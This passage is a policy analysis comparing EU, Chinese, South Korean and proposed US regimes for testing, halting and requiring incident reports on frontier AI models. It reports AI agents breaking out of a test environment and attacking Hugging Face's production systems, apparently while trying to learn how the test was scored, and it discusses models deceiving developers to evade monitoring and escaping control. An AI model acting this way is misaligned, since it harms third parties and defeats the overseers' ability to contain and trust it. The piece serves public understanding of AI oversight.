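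Some lawmakers who worked on the Act doubt that the Commission would win in court. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development and leave Europeans "unprotected", according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. The Commission rejects this, and no court has decided the question. A fine over the summer's incidents would probably lead to the first ruling.

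The Code of Practice fills part of the gap, because its signatories promised to test their models during development and to reassess the risks after a serious incident. But if the Act does not cover an unreleased model, the AI Office may have no power to check whether its developer kept those promises.

### China's tests before public release

China, unlike the EU, checks generative AI services before the public can use them. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and an official filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which covers practically every general chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, runs the system and has accepted several hundred services.

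The company first tests the service itself or hires an assessor. The testing follows detailed requirements that a national standards committee issued in February 2024 and later made a national standard. The company then submits the results and information about its training data and safeguards to the regulator's provincial office. Officials there review the file and can put their own questions to the model before sending the case to the national regulator. They can ask for changes and further tests, so approval can take months. A company that builds an app on a model already on file usually completes a simpler registration.

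The 2024 requirements are more specific than anything in the AI Act. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of questions that it should answer, so a company cannot pass with a model that refuses everything.

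Most of the 31 risks concern content. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or damaging the country's image. The others include discrimination, unfair commercial practices, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A model that can break into a company's network could probably still pass, because the tests examine its answers to questions and do not measure what it could do if it had hacking tools and its safeguards were removed.

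Chinese authorities know about the more catastrophic risks. An early draft of the requirements, from October 2023, urged companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, or help make malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, discusses loss of control and weapons at greater length, but it is only guidance. The regulator could add tests for these risks to the filing process without new powers, which would give it something close to the licensing system that some American legislators want.

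The rules don't apply to an organisation that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could use a very capable model internally for months, or sell it only abroad, without undergoing the security assessment. After a public launch, officials can inspect the service and require its provider to explain the training data and algorithms, and to give technical help. They can also order the provider to suspend the service.

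### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. Most of it promotes the industry or regulates AI in sensitive uses such as health care and hiring. Article 32 covers the most powerful systems, which a government decree defines partly by training compute (10^26 operations). Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

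If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents and send officials to inspect the company's premises. If it finds one, it can order the company to stop or correct it. The act does not expressly let officials run their own tests on a model. The ministry might argue that its power to investigate includes testing, but a foreign developer whose models are on servers abroad could easily contest that. The country's AI Safety Institute, a government-backed research body that opened in 2024, evaluates models in cooperation with companies.

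South Korea's penalties are small for frontier developers. A company that defies a corrective order from the ministry faces a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. Assessing its risks badly does not by itself lead to a fine. The government also promised at least a year without fines so that companies could adapt. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country, which gives the ministry someone to contact.

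The three systems compare as follows.

| | European Union | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests first | The developer | The developer or an assessor it hires | The developer |
| Can officials test the model? | Yes, themselves or through experts | Yes, before and after launch | Not expressly |
| Clearance before release | No | Yes, for public services | No |
| Order to restrict or stop | Yes, on the EU market | Yes | Yes, after a violation |
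| Main focus | Systemic risks, such as weapons and loss of control | Illegal or politically unacceptable content | Safety risks across the life cycle |
| Model used only inside the company | Disputed | Not covered by the generative AI rules | Unclear |

### Why give a regulator standing powers

A standing power lets officials follow up on a doubt. When Virkkunen's staff received incomplete answers, they sent more questions without having to accuse anyone of breaking the law. If the next answers are also incomplete, they can demand access to a model that is on the market. In the same position, UK AISI could only ask again, and the state officials who enforce SB 53 would have to suspect a violation before they could investigate.

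A written power also gives developers some idea of what to expect. The AI Act sets out the risks, the steps and the maximum fine, so a developer can read them before training a model. In the United States, Anthropic learned what the government would do about Fable 5 from a letter on a Friday afternoon. A company that dislikes regulation might still prefer a regulator that has to state the legal basis for its requests.

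The power may also encourage companies to disclose incidents even when the Commission doesn't use it. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their summer incidents before announcing them, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They did so just before the Commission could begin imposing fines, so perhaps they wanted a good start with their new regulator. They might have done it anyway. The missing report about RubyGems suggests that the prospect of a fine did not make OpenAI report everything.

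Critics say such a regulator will be too slow. The AI Act became law in August 2024, and more than two years later the Commission was still reading replies to its questions. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. By the time officials have arranged access and tested a model, its successor may be on sale.

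Supporters can answer that delay does less damage under the European system than under a licensing system, because a developer can sell its model while officials examine it, and the provider's own duty to test applies however long they take. But this arrangement helps companies more than it protects the public, since people may already be using a dangerous model while the AI Office prepares its tests. China has the opposite problem, because both the company and the public must wait for the regulator. A deadline for each stage of a European evaluation would help, and the Commission could set one for itself.

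The secrecy of the process is harder to defend. In August the Commission would not name the companies it had questioned. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier has said the rules are working because they made providers hand over information, but he declined to give details, so outsiders cannot judge his claim. Some of this secrecy is necessary to protect weights and safeguards, but the Commission could publish how many evaluations it has begun, how long they took and whether the provider had to change anything. So far it has been more open about its scientific panel, whose members and their interests are public.

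China shows most clearly how a government can use testing for political control. The same authority decides whether a chatbot is safe and whether its answers are politically acceptable, and a company must satisfy it on both before launching. An American critic might add that an official could stretch Europe's list of systemic risks to cover political speech. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) quotes that list as including "harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights".

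The worry is reasonable, but it isn't an argument against every right of access. A legislature can limit compulsory tests to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and can let a court review each demand. The EU allows court review but hasn't limited the tests to those risks. Its broad definition of systemic risk makes that review more important, and nobody yet knows how strictly judges will read the definition.

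In Europe, the more likely political problem is that the Commission will not use its powers. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also has to manage relations with Washington. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and an EU official admitted to AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. Benifei wants the AI Office to have operational independence as well as more staff. South Korea has a milder form of this conflict, because the ministry that enforces the AI Basic Act must also help the country's AI industry grow.

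The US government can also block access directly. After the June export order, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos, and the same official said that this could happen again. If a new order from the US Commerce Department covered a model's weights and the Commission demanded them, an American developer could break US law by sending them to Brussels or EU law by refusing.

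## The case for federal testing with a power to block: bills in the US Congress

No American statute sets up a system for testing frontier models and blocking a release based on the results. Members of Congress have proposed five bills to change that: the FRONTIER Act, the American AI Security Act, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. As of early December 2026, none is law. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

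### Why supporters want a power to block

Neither Executive Order 14409 nor California's SB 53 lets officials stop the release of a model because it did badly on a test. Supporters of a power to block worry that if such a model then helped somebody make a biological weapon, a fine or a lawsuit would come too late. If the developer had published the weights, nobody could recall the copies.

Senator Adam Schiff of California, who sponsors the MONITOR Act, said in October that there was "too much of a collective action problem" for the industry to police itself, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. If one rule bound every company, a developer that delayed a model to repair its safeguards would lose fewer sales to rivals.

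Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a broad coalition, including Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders on September 16. They asked Congress to have the government set binding safety standards and to require independent evaluations both before internal use and before release. They welcomed the companies' voluntary transparency commitments but wrote that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

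A statute might also appeal to people who dislike regulation. The government already blocked models in June, with a letter that gave no technical findings and offered no appeal. A statute could require written reasons, a hearing and an expiry date.

The weakest part of the case is the record of actual harm. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by the leading labs has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Supporters can fairly reply that the purpose is to act before an incident does that much harm. But legislators would be granting a severe power based mostly on near misses and forecasts, so it matters how much evidence each bill would require before officials could use that power.

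### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that also covered schools, jobs and research. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft on June 4. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, it would have given CAISI a basis in statute and $100 million a year for three years. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, notes that the draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST and given it a "quasi-regulatory role". CAISI would have licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs), and large developers would have had to hire one. The summary lists no emergency power to halt a model.

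Several members of both parties backed the draft, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, contains the safety provisions and adds the power to halt a model. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong analysis, calls it "still a visibility bill at heart" but with "a big stick attached".

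### What an IVO could do

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let developers release models without waiting for permission. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license independent verification organizations (IVOs), and each of the very largest developers would have to retain one. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, notes that the next tier of developers would need only an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

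An IVO would have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. It would cover models the developer uses only internally, and would report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time. To get a licence, an IVO would need Commerce to approve its methods, though the bill doesn't prescribe particular tests.

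The IVO would judge whether, with the developer's precautions in place, the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a strange standard for a safety test, because large benefits can offset a serious risk. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that does $10 billion in damage. The expected loss is $10 million, and a popular model could easily produce benefits worth many times that. The bill only requires IVOs to consider the probability and size of the benefits and harms, so an IVO could give extra weight to disasters. Two careful IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

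If an IVO finds the precautions inadequate, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough, and Commerce gets the opinion within 30 days of the original report. The bill does not expressly require the developer to follow the IVO's recommendations, although Commerce's rules could require some corrective action. If they don't, the developer could keep selling a model that its IVO considers inadequately protected, unless the danger is serious enough for an emergency order.

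### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This finding requires a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime largely on its own, or escaping human control.

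The bill defines an imminent risk as a "present or impending" one. This seems to mean that the risk must exist now, though the harm could be months away. A developer would argue that "imminent" requires more than that, and a court might agree.

An IVO that found such a risk and inadequate precautions would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without a referral. He would normally begin with a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but he could skip the notice if the danger left no time for it. The developer would have ten days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. He would have to show the developer the information he relied on and prove that adequate evidence supported the order.

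A provisional order would expire after at most 45 days, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts. To keep the restriction in place, he would have to issue a final order with written findings while the provisional one was still in force. A final order would last 90 days, and he could renew it only with a new finding. Violating either kind of order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

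Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. A court could review the evidence for a provisional order only after a final order followed, though the developer could bring a constitutional claim earlier. The June restriction on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so under the Act it could have begun and ended without a judge considering the evidence. But the Secretary would have had to state his reasons, set conditions for lifting the order and send Congress a copy within three days. He might also have struggled to justify the order, because help with a cyber weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available", and Anthropic found that older public models could do the same work.

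The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That is a valuable protection, but an official could try to get around it by citing another reason, such as the risk of a foreign intelligence service obtaining the model.

### Testing by the government itself

The American AI Security Act would assign testing to the NSA. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on November 10. According to MeriTalk, developers would give the agency information about a model's training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would look for skills that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A substantial modification to the model would require another review.

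Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He has a good point about clearances, since some of the most useful comparisons may involve classified weaknesses or foreign attack tools. But the NSA is an awkward choice because it also breaks into foreign computer systems, and a developer may wonder whether the agency is studying its model to make it safer or to use it.

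The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline on November 19 and had released a discussion draft by December 4. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

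Testing before internal use would close a gap that most of the other approaches leave. It would apply to a model like the early Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff used before the company announced it. It might also have helped with this summer's escapes, but only if evaluators had examined the models before the companies began their own risky tests.

The draft would also let CAISI make a company set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it uses to develop them. CAISI could also require a certain amount of human oversight. For instance, a company might have to cap its increase in computing power over six months, or have people approve each major research decision. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

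They think the draft's biggest problem is delay. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill on July 1, 2027, the routine tests might not begin until January 2029.

### Licences and kill switches

Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest licensing proposal of the five. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, though IVOs rather than government staff would do the testing. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed in 2025 to make tests by the Energy Department a condition of deployment, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

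In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff welcomed the suggestion of putting truly independent monitors inside AI companies, but wanted a law that applied to every company. Under a licence, the developer has to satisfy the government before anyone outside the company can use the model. A model whose risks nobody understands is more likely to reach the public under an emergency order, because the government has to establish the danger.

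The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would make companies keep the ability to stop their systems, much as California's SB 1047 would have done, but it would not create a test. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, but it would first have to consult Commerce and intelligence officials.

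Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the bill might not have applied to it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents in structured testing. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The government could argue that the incident was no longer part of the test once the agent reached Hugging Face, but it would still have to explain how an unreleased model was a covered system.

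### The bills compared

The table describes the July text of the FRONTIER Act. A dash marks a point that is unclear from the accounts by MeriTalk, Broadband Breakfast, and Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Licensed IVOs | NSA | Government evaluators inside companies | IVOs | Nobody |
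| At what stage | Throughout, including internal use | Before release, and again after a substantial modification | Before internal use and before release | Before release | After an incident |
| Standard | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk; for a halt, imminent catastrophic risk | Cyber threats and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Government safety standards | — | A covered incident |
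| Who can block | Secretary of Commerce | NSA, in effect, through its recommendations | Secretary of Commerce | New regulator in Commerce | Homeland Security |
| If the government is late | No approval needed; provisional order lapses | Developer may release | — | — | No review to wait for |
| Appeal | Hearing; court review after a final order | — | Sponsors promise due process | — | — |
| When it takes effect | Power to halt on enactment; IVO duty within a year of the first suitable licence | — | Power to halt almost at once; most of the rest after 18 months | — | Rules due 90 days after enactment |
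| Status, early December 2026 | In House Energy and Commerce Committee | In House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees | Discussion draft | Introduced in the Senate | In House Homeland Security Committee |

In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a combined AI bill ready for a floor vote in December. His co-sponsor, Trahan, has since gone further with a revision of November 19 that would preserve stronger state laws. Obernolte had not formally joined it by December 4. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revision keeps the IVOs and a power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards.

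Lieu wants the House to pass his bill before this Congress ends. If it doesn't, he will be in a better position in January, when he takes the fourth-ranking post in the Democratic leadership. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another bill on catastrophic risks.

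The Democratic victories in November make a strict bill more likely to reach a vote, but not necessarily to become law. With 56 senators, Democrats would need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and they have too few seats in either chamber to override a veto alone. President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more regulation. A bill with a Republican sponsor, like the SAFE AI draft, probably has a better chance than its ambition suggests, though it would still need more Republican support.

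### One model under two bills

Suppose the American AI Security Act is fully in force and a developer has a model ready for release on March 1, 2028. The model can break into hospital networks on its own, which the company's tests missed. The company gives the NSA access on March 1. On March 20 the agency finds the problem and recommends a filter. The company finishes the filter on April 10 and can then release the model.

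If the NSA had found nothing, the company would still have waited until the review ended on March 31, or April 30 with the extension. If the agency had missed its final deadline, the company could have released the model with the flaw. A careful company would submit the model in January to avoid the wait, but the NSA would then be testing an unfinished model, and later changes might require a second review.

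Suppose instead that the FRONTIER Act is in force. The company publishes its required report and releases the model on March 1. On March 10 its IVO concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and refers the matter to the Secretary of Commerce by March 13. The Secretary gives the company two days to respond, then issues a provisional order on March 15.

The company applies for a hearing the same day, so the Secretary must decide by April 14. If he decides that day, the provisional order will lapse on April 21 unless he has issued a final one. A final order issued on April 14 would last until July 13, and the company could then go to court. If it repaired the model first, it could ask the Secretary to lift the order, and he would have 14 days to answer.

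With these dates, the NSA review keeps the dangerous model from the public but also delays every harmless model. The FRONTIER Act allows harmless models to be released immediately but leaves hospitals exposed for two weeks. The Act would work better if the IVO noticed the danger during internal use, because the Secretary could then act before March 1. Under either bill, the result depends heavily on whether the tester finds the flaw.

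### What OpenAI and Anthropic would accept

OpenAI published a federal blueprint the day after President Trump signed the June order. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the blueprint would make CAISI the government's main evaluator of frontier models. CAISI would also measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Developers would have to let CAISI test their models before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and developers could release a model if its test ran late.

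This is a weaker position than OpenAI took in 2023, when it advocated licensing powerful models, according to CSIS. A compulsory test without a veto would still be useful, because officials would learn of dangers that a company might otherwise not disclose. They could then use export controls, as they did in June. But the decision to block a model would again depend on a power that has no published standard for models and offers little chance of appeal.

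In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that includes a power to block. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The danger would have to be about as severe as under the FRONTIER Act. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to Commerce.

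Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He allowed that a weaker shutdown power might make sense if one feared that a president would use the power against a company he disliked. The administration's treatment of Anthropic makes that fear easy to understand. The blogger thezvi is much harsher in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thinks Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone.

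Requiring a judge's approval seems a sensible protection, as long as the judge can rule within hours. The FRONTIER Act could adopt part of this protection by letting the Secretary halt a model at once but requiring a court to review the evidence within a week or so. The government could still act quickly in an emergency, and the developer would not have to wait up to 45 days for a judge.

### Delay, capture and the advantage to large companies

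The obvious objection to any review before release is that it causes delay. Gottheimer's bill sets a fixed deadline and lets the developer release the model if the government misses it. This protects companies well, but it also means that models could be released before an understaffed NSA finishes reviewing them. A developer might even benefit from answering the agency's questions slowly. Congress could prevent that by pausing the countdown until the NSA has the access it needs.

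The SAFE AI draft might also shorten the wait, because evaluators already inside the company could start before the model is finished. But evaluators who work with a company's staff every day may come to share their outlook or hope for a job there. Economists and lawyers call it regulatory capture when a regulator ends up serving the industry it regulates.

IVOs are vulnerable to capture because the developer chooses and presumably pays them. The FRONTIER Act addresses this with rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and with a yearly report by Congress's auditors on how independent the IVOs are. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the bill shields IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed, so the threat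 of losing the licence has to be the main deterrent to careless assessments.

An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, gives a different reason for using private verifiers. Nobody yet knows when a tester has done enough to call a model safe, and the author expects a licensed industry to attract the money and talent to work that out. That may be right in the long run, but it is less reassuring for the first few years, when the government would rely on IVOs that were still inventing their tests.

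Critics also fear that heavy rules will protect the largest companies from competition. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, replied in a statement reposted by Capitol Releases that the FRONTIER Act applies to "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", not startups. That is a fairly good answer for this bill, because its most expensive duties fall only on the largest spenders. It is a weaker defense of requiring approval before release, because a company with several models on sale can survive a 60-day wait much more easily than a newcomer with one model and investors to pay.

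### Whether a power to block would help China

The objection that has most influenced the Trump administration is that American rules would let China catch up. Blocking an American model does nothing about a Chinese model with the same abilities. Anthropic's comparisons with other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, suggest that this concern is realistic.

Schiff says oversight should reduce the harms without weakening America's ability to compete. As MeriTalk reports it, this is more a goal than an argument, but some of the bills have a better answer. Under those bills, a developer waiting for the NSA to finish could keep using the model internally and continue its research. It would lose revenue and customer feedback, which matter, but it could keep building the next model. A short delay before release therefore need not reduce the United States' technical lead by much.

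That answer does not work for the SAFE AI draft's limits on development, which are meant to slow the research itself. If CAISI held American companies to a slower pace and Chinese companies kept going, the American lead would shrink. Supporters would have to argue that losing control of a model is a worse danger than a smaller lead, or get China to accept similar limits.

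## Which events should start a duty to disclose

Officials with the power to halt a model can act in time only if someone reports the danger to them. A law could require that report at almost any point in a model's life, from the plan to train it to the first injury it causes. An early report gives officials time to act, but the developer knows little at that stage. A report made after an injury can draw on better facts, but it comes too late to prevent that injury.

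### Before and during training

The rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 but never finalised would have started the duty earliest, before a training run began. The state laws have no similar requirement, though New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* comes closest. From January, a large developer may not develop a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with the office that administers the act. The statement lists the company's addresses, its main owners and three people to contact, but includes no information about the model. The company renews the statement every two years or when its details change, not for each training run.

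In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. The company does not have to report that it has started the run. The main immediate effect is that it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

The European Union requires providers to report models that reach a compute threshold. Article 52 of the AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once a model reaches 10^25 operations, or once the provider knows that it will. Companies allocate computing power well in advance, so the notice can arrive before training ends. The provider can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. An advantage of this trigger is that it is hard to dispute whether it has occurred. But a count of operations reveals little about what a model can do, and the notice can come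 before anyone has tested the finished model.

### A dangerous test result

A duty could instead begin when the developer learns what its model can do. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a bill Representative Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on June 25, 2026, takes this approach. A developer would have seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce once it knew, or reasonably believed, that a model could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would also have to report a model that showed, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up AI research, if the developer thought this could seriously affect security or public safety.

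Under such a law, officials would probably have learned about Mythos Preview's hacking skills before Anthropic announced the model. However, most later frontier models would also meet the cyber criterion, so the reports would soon become routine. It is unclear when a developer "reasonably believes" that a model has a capability. A developer whose model succeeded in only some attempts, as Mythos Preview did in UK AISI's tests, might run more tests before deciding that the reporting period had begun. A developer that did not test for a capability might have nothing to report.

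Under the three state laws, a bad test result does not by itself start a deadline for disclosure. The public gets a summary when the developer releases the model. The state may get one sooner, but only if the test was part of an assessment of risks from internal use.

### Use inside the company

New York and Illinois follow California in requiring large developers to send summaries of those assessments to the state, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another schedule, but in New York the state office must approve the change. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's whole text in May, similarly requires approval from the state's emergency agency.

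None of these duties begins when employees start using a model, so a developer could launch a model like Mythos Preview before its first quarterly summary was due. The summary also has to cover only "any assessment" of the risk, so a developer that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. The developer could not safely ignore internal risks altogether, though, because its published framework must cover them. The FRONTIER Act would go somewhat further by requiring large developers to report catastrophic risk from internal use, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

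Legislators could fill this gap by requiring a developer to send the state a short notice when it decides to use a model "extensively internally". This would add fairly little work, because developers are already expected under the state laws to review their risk assessments at that point. Officials would then learn that the model exists while they could still ask questions about it.

### Release and later changes

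Release is the easiest trigger to observe. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act all require a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The California Legislature defined "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, excluding cases where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview would probably count, because the partners used it to find flaws in their own software.

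The weakness is that the report can appear at the same time as the model. Officials then have no time to read it before the release, and if the developer has published the weights, officials can do little afterwards.

The same laws require a new report when a developer releases a substantially modified version. In California, New York and Illinois, large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide which changes are substantial. One developer might treat the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested as a routine update, while another might write a new report. The FRONTIER Act would give the new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set common criteria.

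Even common criteria could miss some changes. A developer can make a model more dangerous without retraining it, by connecting it to new tools or relaxing its safeguards, and could then argue that the model itself had not changed.

### Theft of the model

Theft of a model's weights is a strong candidate for immediate reporting because the developer cannot get them back, and the thief can remove the safeguards and run the model in private. Yet New York and Illinois kept California's rule that a theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. By then the thief may have had the model for months, and the developer may never learn that its stolen model contributed to the harm.

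The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the injury requirement, so unauthorised access to the weights is enough to trigger disclosure. The AI Incident Reporting Act would also cover a failed theft that the developer thought had a credible chance of succeeding. Other developers' security teams could then prepare, if officials passed on the warning. In Europe, companies that signed the Code of Practice promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including theft of its weights, within five days.

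The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights as an incident, but it oddly leaves out theft of the weights by a human hacker.

### What counts as an incident

The laws differ most on what counts as an incident when a model misbehaves but nobody is hurt. The Illinois row in this table follows the May amendment.

| Law or bill | Does theft of the weights count? | Does loss of control count? | Exclusion for testing | Deadline | What starts the clock |
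|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Only if it results in death or injury | Only if it causes death or injury | Deception in a test designed to elicit it | 15 days | Discovering the incident |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
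| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, under the Code | If it leads to serious harm or, under the Code, a serious cybersecurity breach | Disputed for models not yet on the market | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 to 15 days | Code: awareness that the model was involved |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | Yes | Deception in a test designed to elicit it | None given in the sponsor's summary | None given in the sponsor's summary |
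| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Only if the model obtains its own weights | Yes | All red-teaming and other structured testing | 15 days | Becoming aware of the incident |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Yes, including credible attempts | Yes | Narrow, with several conditions | 7 days | Knowledge or reasonable belief |

All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. All three also cover two other kinds of incident. One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which in practice seems to mean more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

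The AI Act's term "serious incident" covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code gives signatories two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harms.

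California and New York each require reports to a single state office, while Illinois requires them to both its emergency agency and its Attorney General. In Europe, reports go to the AI Office. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act would send reports to the Commerce Department, and the AI Kill Switch Act would send them to Homeland Security.

New York and Illinois will keep individual reports out of the public record, as California does. New York's first anonymised summary is due in January 2028, and the Illinois amendment allows until January 2029 for the first one there. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by Morrison Foerster lawyers, gives January 1, 2027 as the date the Illinois act takes effect, so the public could wait two years for even a summary covering an incident in the act's first weeks.

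### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems when its agents left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released, and reports that, while looking for answers to the test, they compromised the production systems that Hugging Face's customers use. METR, an independent testing group, investigated and published its findings in August 2026. It found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, and that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

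The attack took place on July 11–13, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI. On July 20 OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, and announced this the next day.

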